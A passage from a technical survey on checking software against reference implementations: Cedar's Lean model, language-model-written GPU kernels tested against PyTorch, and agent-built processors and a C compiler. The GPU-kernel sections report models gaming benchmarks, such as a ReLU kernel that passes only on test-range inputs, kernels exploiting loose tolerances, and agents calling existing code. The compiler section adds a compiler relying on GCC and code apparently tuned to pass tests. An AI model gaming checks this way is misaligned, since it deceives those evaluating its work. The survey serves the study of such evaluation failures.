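Every day the team tests each target for six hours on four virtual processors. The six-hour limit is arbitrary, although coverage has usually levelled off by then. The eight tests in their table would take 192 processor-hours a day. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, says Cedar now runs about 100 million comparisons a night. At the times he gives, 5 microseconds for Lean and 7 for Rust, the comparisons would take one processor about 20 minutes.

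Generating good test inputs was harder than getting enough computing time. If the test harness generates a policy, a request and the application's data independently, the policy usually refers to things that do not exist, and the test exercises little besides error handling. The team therefore generates a description of the data first, then data, policies and requests that fit it. Even when the tests had run every line of code, 35.5% of the policy conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

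The random tests also missed nine known faults. They never produced an input that triggered three of these, including one in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Three more involved malformed policies or data descriptions, which the generators did not make, and the last three were in functions that no test called.

### Cedar's rules for changes and releases

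AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date, a rule de Moura repeated in his April 2026 talk. The rule also affects which features Cedar gets. Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), the design proposal for supporting dates and times, says the team wants to model anything it adds to the language in Lean. Cedar added dates and times in language version 4.3 in April 2025, and its Lean documentation now contains a definition of them.

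The team has also replaced the reference model, which was first written in Dafny, another language for verified programs. Lean was better suited to proofs about the whole language, according to Cedar's 2023 proposal to move to it, and the team retired the Dafny version in March 2024. An existing harness makes such a change less risky because it checks the new model against the same production code.

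AWS also has a reference that changes faster than Cedar's. De Moura describes a compiler for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, whose instruction set changes several times a week. Hardware and verification engineers share a Lean simulator of the instruction set, and the team uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to keep up with the changes. De Moura does not say how much of each update a person reads, which matters if the simulator is to define correct behavior.

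Cedar's release rule covers only the parts that have models. In July 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-55772 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, described a fault in the Java version of Cedar. The Java code passes requests to the Rust evaluator as text, and it did not check whether outside data used names with a special meaning in that format. In some applications, an attacker could therefore make the evaluator treat plain data as a reference to a user or resource. The evaluator could match the model exactly and still reach the wrong decision because it received the wrong request.

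De Moura's talk also includes a small example in which a proof replaces the harness. He wrote a six-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, then asked an AI system for a version that does not run out of memory on very deep trees, with a proof that both give the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. Since the proof covers every input, a reader who accepts the six lines needs only to check that the theorem compares the right two functions, and to trust Lean and its compiler. But both functions were in Lean, while Cedar's production code is in Rust. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), a talk by an AWS engineer, names Verus and Aeneas as tools that may allow proofs about Rust, but Cedar's Rust code still relies on the nightly comparison.

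## GPU kernels written by language models and checked against PyTorch

De Moura's AI system produced a proof along with its fast function. Most GPU kernels written by language models have no proof, so researchers compare their outputs with those of a program in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks. The PyTorch program is short and readable because a single line can multiply two matrices or apply a softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1.

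### How KernelBench tests a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 PyTorch programs: 100 with a single operation, 100 with a short chain of operations and 50 with a complete neural network. The language model receives a program and the code that generates its test inputs, which fixes the size and number format of the data. It has to return a faster replacement, often with kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for its GPUs. The harness runs both programs on five random inputs of that size and accepts the replacement if its outputs are within a tolerance of PyTorch's. It also times both programs.

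A model's score is the share of tasks on which its kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch. In February 2025, the best models managed this on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Most failed kernels either crashed or did not compile. Reasoning models had fewer of these failures but were about as likely as other models to write kernels that ran but returned wrong values.

Unlike Spike or ShardStore's hash table, the PyTorch program is already fast, because the line that a person reads calls kernels optimized by human experts. Some of those kernels are closed-source, so anyone who approves the line is trusting PyTorch's developers and NVIDIA to get the arithmetic right. Generated kernels are also timed against the PyTorch program, so the program's settings affect the speed score as well as the correctness check.

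### Tasks whose answer never changes

Some of the 250 programs do not compute anything useful. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes filters that removed 45 of them. One type takes the mean of a softmax, which turns a row of n numbers into fractions that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n. Another applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to x − 2, so the answer is always 0 if x is always between 0 and 1.

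METR also found operations whose output barely changes from one random input to the next, such as the mean of a very large array. The mean of a billion random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5 to within about 0.00001. A kernel that always returned 0.5 would pass the check on any number of such inputs. METR fixed some of these tasks by varying the spread of the random values.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excludes three tasks whose output is zero for every possible input. One of them replaces every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0. GPT-5.5's kernels for the three tasks return zeros directly, and the harness timed them at 71, 34 and 235 times the speed of PyTorch. These kernels are correct, because the reference returns zeros too. More test inputs would not have revealed the problem, but a person who read the few lines of PyTorch carefully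 could have noticed that the task was pointless.

### Planted errors and the length of a softmax row

KernelBench's five inputs have different values but the same size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, June 2026 preprint) examines which faults get past a check of this kind. The study used 24 small kernels, 15 correct and 9 with a planted error. Most are written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, and the rest are stand-ins that run on a CPU. The errors are modeled on known mistakes by language models, such as leaving out a square root or overwriting a running total instead of adding to it. Because Sarkar planted the errors, the study does not measure any model's error rate.

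The reference computes each operation in FP64 (double precision) and rounds the result to the kernel's format. For each test, the harness picks the data size from a list of ordinary and awkward sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. The harness ran 30 tests per kernel in FP32 and 30 in FP16, about 1,440 in all. All nine faulty kernels failed and all 15 correct ones passed. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of flash attention and repeated the tests on five GPU models, with the same pass and fail results on each.

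One of the softmax kernels shows why the size matters. A softmax raises e to the power of each number in the row and divides by the total. The kernel loads numbers in blocks, so if a row has three numbers and the block has four places, it has to put something in the fourth. The right filler is minus infinity, because e to that power is 0. The faulty kernel uses 0 instead, and e⁰ is 1. For a row containing 1, 2 and 3, this gives:

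| Filler | Total | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 2.718 + 7.389 + 20.086 + 0 = 30.193 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| 0 | 2.718 + 7.389 + 20.086 + 1 = 31.193 | 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 |

A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the wrong filler never enters the calculation. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with random sizes, 6 of 10 with only awkward sizes, and none of 10 with only regular sizes. Five random inputs at one regular size are therefore no more likely to expose this fault than one. If each test used a new random size and had a 13 in 30 chance of exposing the fault, five tests would miss it only about 6% of the time.

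In follow-up work, Sarkar found that a test list without the awkward sizes caught none of the faults that depend on size. To choose those sizes, a tester needs to know that GPU kernels work in blocks, but not how any particular kernel does so.

Sarkar also reports that a simple check at one size passed all nine faulty kernels. This is believable for the softmax fault but not for all the others. One kernel leaves out the factor of 0.5 in GELU, a function that networks apply to each number separately, so its outputs are twice the correct value at any size. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84. Sarkar attributes the pass to a tolerance wider than the error, but KernelBench's tolerance in FP32 is 0.0001. The faulty matrix multiplication gives wrong results whenever it has more than one product to add up, as nearly every real one does. The study is good evidence for varying the size,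 but little evidence of how much KernelBench itself misses.

### Test values between 0 and 1

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, kept the input sizes fixed and varied the values. KernelBench's standard inputs are mostly random numbers between 0 and 1. They added three hidden versions of each input: one multiplied by 3, one multiplied by 0.01 and one with the signs reversed.

ReLU leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that simply returned its input under the test conditions, and the standard harness, which used inputs in that range, recorded it as correct and 374 times as fast as PyTorch. When the signs of the inputs were reversed, the output was wrong by as much as 1. The kernel also contained an ordinary ReLU routine for other cases, so Zhang and colleagues consider the shortcut deliberate.

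Seven models each made five attempts at every task. On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard check and failed a hidden one. Of those 35 tasks, 26 were single operations. The 14% is not a rate of cheating, because some of the kernels just had poor arithmetic. One of them, also by GPT-5.5, computes a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct and needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose precision by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The variance of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 is 2/3, but in FP32 both terms round to 100,020,000 and the answer is 0. The kernel's errors were below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled inputs and 0.089 on the shrunken ones.

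GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the standard procedure and 0.88 times under the new one. Most of that drop came from turning on TF32 for PyTorch rather than from wrong answers. TF32, the lower-precision format from the CUTLASS case, makes PyTorch's matrix multiplications much faster. On chains of operations, this change alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests mattered more, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the TF32 change. TF32 is turned on by one global setting outside the program that defines the task, so a person who had read only that program would not know which speed the kernels had to beat.

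Zhang and colleagues also widened the tolerance to 0.001, ten times KernelBench's, to allow for sums added in a different order. They estimate a rounding error of about 0.00012 for a sum of a million numbers, but they use a rounding unit twice its real size, so 0.00006 would be nearer. They add that several sums in a row could bring the error to 0.0006. At KernelBench's tolerance, GPT-5.5's pass rate on single operations falls from 99% to 83%. Its average speed rises from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because most of the kernels that drop out are slow. The pass rates don't distinguish the faulty kernels from those that only rounded differently. A higher-precision reference, which settled the FlashAttention case, would probably separate most of them.

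### Wrong kernels that passed the hidden tests

After these changes, 453 kernels still passed the harness's correctness checks and ran faster than PyTorch. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read each one and look for shortcuts. Both models flagged the same six kernels. The team read those six and judged four of them to be wrong.

One of the four computes a loss, a measure of prediction error, from a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions. The PyTorch program multiplies each prediction by the target for its column and returns the average, but the kernel used the target for the row. Since all the numbers are random, the two averages typically differ by only about 0.00001 on the standard inputs, within even the stricter tolerance. In a table of 10 rows and 1,000 columns, they would usually differ by far more.

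Another kernel computes a running product along a row and stops when it reaches 0, leaving zeros in the remaining places. If the product never reaches 0, the kernel keeps multiplying, so Claude was wrong to object that it fails on such inputs. GPT-5.5 found the real difference, which is that if a NaN or an infinity comes after the zero, PyTorch returns NaN and the kernel returns 0. The reference BLAS also loses NaNs by skipping zeros, but here the shortcut is in the fast version. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether anyone needs the NaN.

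The count of four looks too low. Claude alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance.

When the team generated the four kernels again without showing the models the test inputs or their dimensions, the shortcuts no longer worked. But the team doesn't recommend hiding the dimensions in general, because a kernel written for specific dimensions can be much faster. One of GPT-5.5's kernels has a loop fixed at 64 steps, the number of channels in the test, and runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Both language models had flagged it as a cheat, but the team overruled them.

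Sarkar would count a kernel as wrong if it failed at other sizes. The PyTorch program accepts any size, so it can't settle this disagreement. Someone has to specify, in the task or the harness, which sizes the kernel must handle. If a kernel will only run at one size, Zhang and colleagues seem right to allow the fixed loop, provided the kernel rejects other sizes instead of returning wrong numbers.

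### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal reported a weakness that no choice of inputs would have fixed in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (September 2026). They ran KernelBench's first 60 single-operation tasks in BF16, where the tolerance is 0.01. One task applies a softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The fractions in each row add up to 1, so each is about 0.0000025, or about four thousand times smaller than the tolerance, and a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Such a kernel would pass four of the 60 tasks in BF16 and two in FP32.

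An earlier fix may have made this worse. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, dozens of tasks originally finished in microseconds, so launch time hid differences in kernel quality. The lab enlarged the data to make the timing fairer, but lengthening a row in a softmax makes each output smaller.

Two kernels in the team's own results passed in this way:

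- One applied the softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, but the outputs were still only about 0.001. The harness scored it as 1.74 times as fast as PyTorch, and for two days the team considered it their best result.
- The other filled only 0.3% of its output and scored 283 times. The team investigated because no kernel could be that much faster at a task limited by memory speed.

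KernelBench's checker for cheating missed both, since it looks for calls to existing libraries and these kernels made none.

Agarwal and colleagues then verified every claimed speedup again with four further checks:

1. The overall error must be below 2% of the size of the reference's output, and the largest single error below 5% of its largest value.
2. The kernel must have filled about as much of the output as the reference does. Some correct kernels fill only part of it, for example when half of a matrix is zero.
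3. The output must have any property that the operation guarantees, such as softmax rows that add up to 1.
4. The kernel must still be faster when timed again in a separate process.

They say any one of the first three checks would have caught both kernels. That seems wrong for the second check, because the rows from the kernel that worked in pieces added up to exactly 384, so it must have filled its whole output. The third check needs no reference, just as LAPACK tests a solution against the original equations.

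Four tasks were no longer informative, which left 56. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of these, and 22 of the kernels were faster than PyTorch after the extra checks. The median speedup was 1.235×. Three other claimed speedups disappeared when the team timed them again.

The new checks also rejected correct kernels at first. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights over an image, and PyTorch fills the grid with random numbers when it creates the layer. The harness creates one layer for the reference and another for the kernel under test, so it must reset the random number generator before each to give them the same weights. The team had left out a reset, and three convolution kernels that were correct to within BF16 rounding appeared to be 140% wrong.

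That figure suggested that the two programs were computing unrelated things. Two unrelated outputs of the same size, with positive and negative values that average out to zero, differ by about √2 times that size, or 141%. A genuine fault would produce an error close to that only by chance.

Agarwal and colleagues count ten measurement mistakes of their own over 19 experiments, each of which first led them to a confident, wrong conclusion. Two of the mistakes hid real speedups. They found four by running a positive control, a hand-written kernel that they knew to be correct, through the whole harness, so that a rejection would mean the harness was at fault.

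### Atrex-Bench and kernels from Alibaba's servers

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Atrex-Bench, a benchmark of 30 operations at 440 different data sizes. Its tasks come from records of Alibaba's own AI servers, while KernelBench's are exercises. For each operation, they rewrote the production kernel's logic as a plain PyTorch file, which they call an executable specification, and validated the file against the kernel. Coding agents can read this file, the input generator and the list of sizes, but not the name of the original kernel or the speed target.

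Once a kernel compiles, the harness compares it with the reference on five sets of random inputs at each size, and all five must match to within 0.01 plus 5% of the reference's value. This tolerance is loose even for BF16, which most of the operations use, because a kernel that made every output 4% too large would pass. Kernels that pass go on to a speed test.

The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language so rare that the models' training data is unlikely to have included it. For each program, Yang and colleagues measured the share of GPU time spent in FlyDSL code and compared its speed with that of the production kernel.

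| Agent | Correct (%) | GPU time in FlyDSL code (%) | Speed relative to production kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 71.6 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8 | 43.8 | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5 | 40.1 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3 | 36.4 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2 | 38.6 | 0.33 |

The six agents failed in 683 of 2,640 attempts. In 365 of these, the kernel never compiled. In another 257, about a tenth of all attempts, the kernel ran and returned an output of the right shape but with wrong values, an error that only a comparison with the reference could have exposed.

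In many of the programs that passed, the agent had written little or no kernel code. Some called PyTorch's own attention function, and others called a kernel that the chip's maker had already compiled. Kimi-K2.6 got 23 operations fully correct, but FlyDSL code took up more than half of the GPU time in only 10. The reference specifies the result but not how to compute it, so the comparison correctly accepted these programs, and the team had to measure the FlyDSL requirement separately. A company that only wanted correct answers could accept them too, but most were far slower than the code it already had.

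### Proving a kernel equal to a naive one

Volta, a tool first posted in November 2025, tries to prove that a fast kernel is equal to a naive reference. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, which produces a formula for each output, and then checks whether the two formulas are equal for every input. For example, FlashAttention's softmax first subtracts the largest value M from each number x. This doesn't change the result, because e^(x − M) is e^x divided by e^M, and the factor of e^M cancels out. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used Volta to verify a convolution kernel that a language model had improved over 13 rounds to 1.8 times PyTorch's speed, and three matrix multiplications that Claude Code had written. Each verification took less than three minutes. The work on the convolution also revealed reads past the end of an array, which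 tests had missed because current GPUs return zeros there. Volta assumes exact arithmetic, so it cannot detect a kernel that loses accuracy in BF16. It needs the data sizes in advance, and it compares only one block of the output, assuming the others behave the same way. It also doesn't support square roots, so it could not check the two kernels in which Sarkar left out a square root.

### What the reference settled

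The PyTorch program was at fault only in the tasks whose answer never changes. In the other disputes, its answer was either right or one that nobody had thought about, and the verdict depended on choices made outside the program.

| Study | Settled by the reference | Dependent on the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | The right output for each task | Five inputs at a single size |
| Sarkar | That all nine planted errors give wrong results | Awkward sizes on the list |
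| Zhang and colleagues | The right output for negative, large and tiny values | The decision to try such values, the tolerance and the TF32 setting |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The right output, however small | Errors measured relative to the output, and equal random weights |
| Yang and colleagues | That 257 kernels returned wrong numbers | Detecting programs that called existing kernels |
| Driscoll and colleagues | The formula, for every input value | The data size, and rounding, which Volta ignores |

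## A processor and a C compiler built by agents against existing references

A GPU kernel is short enough for a determined person to read. By early 2026, agents were also building whole systems, including a processor and a C compiler, and testing them against references that people had written years earlier. They tested the processor against the RISC-V simulator Spike and the compiler against GCC, a free compiler that programmers trust but that is far too large to read.

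### A processor from a 219-word document

The processor came from Design Conductor, an agent from the company Verkor. The company's own account, *Design Conductor* by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), reports that the agent turned a 219-word requirements document into several versions of a RISC-V core in 12 hours without human help. Each version ended as a layout file, the drawing a factory would use to make the chip. The best version has a calculated clock rate of 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the document's target of 1.6 GHz. Verkor stopped the agent after it had used a set amount of text, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

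The document specified the basic 32-bit instruction set plus multiplication, a simple five-stage pipeline, at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small benchmark program. It also specified a "cycle-by-cycle integration test" using Spike. Spike does not model the core's clock, so the agent built a harness that compares, in order, the core's registers and memory accesses with Spike's.

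The work went through these steps:

1. The agent wrote a design proposal in prose, with a paragraph or so on each pipeline stage.
2. It reviewed the proposal before writing any circuits. One review traced seven scenarios for the multiplier by hand and listed two major concerns.
3. It wrote each part of the core in Verilog, a hardware language, along with a test for that part.
4. It ran whole programs on the simulated core and compared the results with Spike's.
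5. When every program matched, it changed the design to reach a higher clock rate.

The fourth step exposed a fault in how the core handled jumps. In one test program, the instruction at address 2008 (addresses and values are hexadecimal) jumps to 2020, so the instructions at 200c and 2010 should never run. According to Spike, the program's third register write puts 3224 into register x2, but the core's third write put 300c into x5.

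The agent converted a recording of 403 signals inside the core to a table and searched it with a Python script. The core had already fetched the instruction at 200c when it detected the jump. It should then have flushed, or discarded, that instruction, but the flush circuit didn't work. The instruction adds a constant to its own address and stores the sum in x5. The constant must have been 1000, since 200c + 1000 is 300c, the value written to x5. This wrong write came three clock cycles after the core detected the jump, so the first difference from Spike appeared very soon after its cause.

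The published script has a small flaw. One line is meant to report writes that Spike made and the core did not, but it can never run because the loop stops at the end of the shorter list. If the core froze halfway through a program after only correct writes, the script would report no mismatch. The script was a debugging aid, and the main harness may well check that the program finishes. But the agent also wrote that harness, and someone who trusts Spike has no particular reason to trust the harness.

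Krishna and colleagues name only two of the test programs, CoreMark and one that computes MD5 checksums, and do not say how many there were. That is weak evidence of correctness, since Kabylkas and colleagues found bugs in cores that could run Linux. But a small core with no interrupts has less that can go wrong, and the harness didn't have to tell Spike when an interrupt arrived.

### The limit on cycles per instruction

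When the requirements document had no limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a core that was much slower at branches and at passing results between instructions. Comparing the core with Spike could not reveal this, because a slow core writes the same values to the same registers in the same order as a fast one.

The comparison with Spike passes whether or not a core has a forwarding circuit. Without one, an instruction that needs the previous result must wait until the register holds it. In a five-stage pipeline like Verkor's, the wait adds three cycles, so a chain of additions that each use the previous sum takes about four cycles per addition instead of one.

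The document asked for the highest CoreMark score, but an instruction to maximize a score sets no threshold below which a test fails. The clock target could even lead the agent to build a slower processor. Forwarding lengthens the path that a signal must travel within one cycle, and Krishna and colleagues report that the agent's first forwarding circuits often made this path too long. An agent trying to reach 1.6 GHz might reasonably leave forwarding out. But a core at 1.6 GHz that needs 2.5 cycles per instruction runs 640 million instructions a second, while one at 1.48 GHz that needs 1.5 runs about 987 million.

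Once the document set a limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent added a cycle counter to its harness and divided the count by the number of instructions in Spike's log. The instruction count came from Spike, but a person had to supply the limit. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the input document must be tight and measurable, and that experienced architects will remain critical. Verkor's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (May 2026), lists the need for very precise specifications among the first system's limitations. It also describes how the new version built a much larger design in roughly 80 hours, an accelerator for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory.

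### When the agent writes the model

Verkor's agent could use Spike because it was building a standard processor. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), an agent also wrote the reference. The study's two processors are an 8-bit design loosely based on LEGv8, an instruction set for teaching, and a 32-bit design resembling RISC-V.

The agent starts from a blueprint, a structured file that lists the processor's parts and connections. Some blueprints are more than 1,300 lines long. An engineer can write the blueprint or let the agent draft it. The agent then writes each part and a test for it. When a test fails, the agent proposes a fix and waits for the engineer to approve it. After a set number of failed attempts, for example three, the engineer can edit the code.

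Once the parts work separately, the agent writes a Python model of the instruction set with its own copy of the registers and memory. For each instruction, the model predicts the new values, and the harness compares them with the core's. Mohammed reports that this exposed problems in how the parts interact, which the separate tests had missed.

Different parts repeatedly used different bit patterns for the same instruction. To fix this, Mohammed put a single table of instructions in the blueprint, and the agent regenerated both the circuits and the tests from it. This makes the parts agree with each other, but a wrong entry in the table can now end up in both the core and the tests.

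Both processors passed their tests with empty instruction memory, because the test program fed instructions directly into the top level of the design and the core never had to fetch any. Mohammed had to supply a file of instructions by hand, which exposed several mismatched data widths between parts. The approval step could not have prevented this, because no test had failed, so the engineer had no fix to approve.

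The published test of the 8-bit processor's register file, the circuit that holds the registers, has a similar gap. Register 0 must always hold zero, so the circuit ignores writes to it and returns zero whenever the core reads it. But the test never writes to register 0. It skips that register when it fills the others, and its 100 random cycles choose only registers 1 to 7. A circuit with neither safeguard would pass. Anyone who read the test with the rule about register 0 in mind could find the gap in a few minutes.

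*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, University of Tokyo, October 2026) also uses a custom Python model as the reference. Itoh and Kadomoto do not say who wrote it. Their agents extended a simple RISC-V core into one that reorders instructions and can handle three at a time. As the core completes each instruction in the functional tests, the harness checks the instruction's address and the register value it wrote against the model. A person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work. The records for three of the changes contain 11 messages from that person and 29 candidate designs.

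The finished core runs at 130 MHz on a reconfigurable chip and scores 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz. Verkor's simpler core scores about 2.2, calculated from its published figures, although the two teams may have compiled the benchmark differently.

One candidate core also matched its reference but was a bad design. The agents had improved its branch prediction, and it used fewer cycles than the old version over 10 rounds of CoreMark, but 9.98% more over 8,000 rounds on the real chip. An agent rejected it after two runs on the chip, and a full simulation confirmed the cycle count more than three hours later.

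The agents then measured each round separately and found that the core slowed down abruptly at round 238 and never recovered. The cause was another predictor, which decides whether a load should wait for earlier stores. If the core runs a load too early, it has to repeat the load, and the predictor records that this load should wait next time. In this design it recorded the most cautious setting. A load that always waits never needs repeating, so the setting never changed and the load stayed slow. Clearing the record after a repeat removed the slowdown. The core could compute every value correctly and still slow down this way, so neither the Python model nor Spike would have helped.

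### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A C compiler is harder to specify than a small processor because its output is itself a program. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents write one from scratch. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the computing cost just under $20,000. Anthropic published the compiler in February 2026. It can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families.

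Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the surrounding tools. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared repository, and then merged its changes. At first the agents worked through existing compiler test suites. These contain many small, separate programs, so each agent could take a different failing test. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

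The Linux kernel did not divide so easily. It is one program made from thousands of files, and a single badly compiled file can stop it from working. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle:

1. The harness picks a random set of the kernel's files for the new compiler, and compiles all the others, which are most of the kernel, with GCC.
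2. It combines the results into one kernel and tries it. This is possible because both compilers follow the same calling convention, so code from one can call code from the other.
3. If the kernel works, the fault is not in that set.
4. If the kernel fails, at least one file in the set is at fault. The harness moves some of them back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the suspects.
5. An agent looks at the remaining file and repairs the compiler.

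Trials are more informative when GCC compiles most of the files. The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) counted 2,844 C files in one kernel configuration. Suppose the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. If the new compiler handled a random half of the kernel, the chance of avoiding all 20 would be about one in a million, so almost every trial would fail and give the agents very little information. If it compiled a random 5%, or 142 files, about 36% of trials would work and another 38% would contain exactly one bad file. Repeatedly halving the set of suspect files would then find that file in about eight more builds. Because each agent draws a different set, the agents mostly work on different faults.

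Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. Halving the set of files misses such a fault if the two files land in different halves, because each half then works. Carlini used delta debugging for these faults, which removes smaller and smaller pieces of the set to find the smallest combination that still fails.

Using GCC as a reference, the agents could get a yes-or-no answer about any set of files, as often as they wanted and without a person's help, but the answer did not identify the fault within a file. The harness tested whether the mixed kernel worked, so a fault that left the kernel working could go unnoticed. It did not compare the two compilers' output directly, as Verkor's harness compared register writes, because two correct compilers can translate the same file into very different instructions.

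### Faults that the kernel did not expose

Such faults were common. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes the random C program generators Csmith and YARPGen, investigated early reports that the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. A mistranslated program compiles without an error message but behaves incorrectly when run.

Regehr ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop and shortened each failing program automatically. One of the shortened programs divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the result, which should be 1,119,164,001. He does not give the compiler's wrong answer, but one of the faults he lists could explain this failure. A shortcut for division assumed that unsigned numbers also fit into the signed 32-bit format. Read as signed, this number becomes −937,475,291, and dividing by 3 gives −312,491,763. The fault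 can affect only unsigned numbers of 2,147,483,648 or more, which may be why a kernel could work without exposing it.

Regehr then gave each shortened program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM, another established compiler, as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs ran overnight without a mistranslation. So did about 200,000 Csmith programs, although he had used only YARPGen to find the faults. Short failing programs and trustworthy references were evidently enough for the agent to make repairs that also worked on new programs. Regehr doesn't program in Rust and did not try to understand the fixes. He expects more faults in the parts of C that neither generator produces.

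*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports a similar exercise with a later agent-written compiler, using the Clang compiler as the reference. Of 100 Csmith programs, 61 passed at first and 93 after repairs. The second count uses the same 100 programs that exposed the faults, so it is weaker evidence about new programs than Regehr's overnight runs are.

The kernel result itself depended on GCC. When Carlini wrote his account, the new compiler's assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's. The compiler also calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts an x86 machine, because its own version exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini calls this cheating and lists it among the limitations. An agent with access to the reference can use it as part of the product, as some agents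 in Yang and colleagues' benchmark did when they called existing kernels instead of writing their own.

In an attempt to repeat the kernel build, reported on harshanu.space, all 2,844 files compiled without an error, but linking them into a kernel failed with about 40,000 errors. The results may differ because the two tests used different assemblers or linkers.

The same author compiled SQLite, a widely used database, with both compilers. Both versions answered every query identically, but the new compiler's version took 2 hours and 6 minutes, while GCC's took 10.3 seconds with optimizations turned off. One query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047, accounts for 98% of the new compiler's time. The author attributes the slowdown to poor use of registers, estimated to slow each step about fourfold, and to further delays in the cache. Together those factors would explain a slowdown of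 at most 12 times, but the query was about 158,000 times as slow.

The post also assumes that the query takes about a billion steps. GCC's version would then have run more than 20 billion steps a second, which no single processor core can do. It must have taken a much shorter route to the answer, which the new compiler's version did not take. A mistranslated decision inside SQLite seems a more likely cause than inefficient register use. If so, comparing query results would not catch the bug.

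### What human readers got from the compiler

GCC has been in development since 1987, with thousands of contributors. Agents could use it to check whether a set of files was faulty, but it was not a short reference that a person could read and approve. Anyone who wanted to judge the new compiler had to read the new compiler's code.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and its C compiler Clang, reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls it a "competent textbook implementation", about what a strong team of undergraduates might build before years of refinement. He praises the design documents and finds the overall structure familiar from LLVM. But he found choices that suggest the agents worked toward passing the tests instead of writing code for general use. His examples include an optimizer that works by re-reading assembly text and a parser that recovers badly from errors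 (reproduced in skybrian-links, *The Claude C compiler*, 2026).

He considers a third example the most serious. The compiler seems unable to process the system's header files, which declare the standard functions, and has built-in substitutes for the parts its tests need. Users found a related problem on the first day. The "Hello world" example in the project's own instructions failed to compile on new installations of two Linux distributions because the compiler looked for two headers in the wrong places. Tests of a 100,000-line program on the developers' machines had not caught this.

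*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026), by a veteran compiler writer, reports similar impressions after a few hours with the source. The code is well organised, and each of its 32 directories has a long README, averaging 560 lines, or about 18,000 lines in total. The writer guesses that these files are edited prompts, but Carlini had told the agents to write and update them as a guide for each new session. The READMEs explain the compiler's design, but no test fails if they are wrong. The parser's README, for instance, mentions that the parser does no type checking, while the writer found hardly any type checking anywhere in the compiler.

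The compiler accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same variable twice. Shape of Code attributes this to the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The choice of tests is a simpler explanation, since every file in the kernel is valid C and the compiler never has to reject one. GCC could have served as the oracle here too, with a harness that gave invalid programs to both compilers and reported each one that only GCC rejected.

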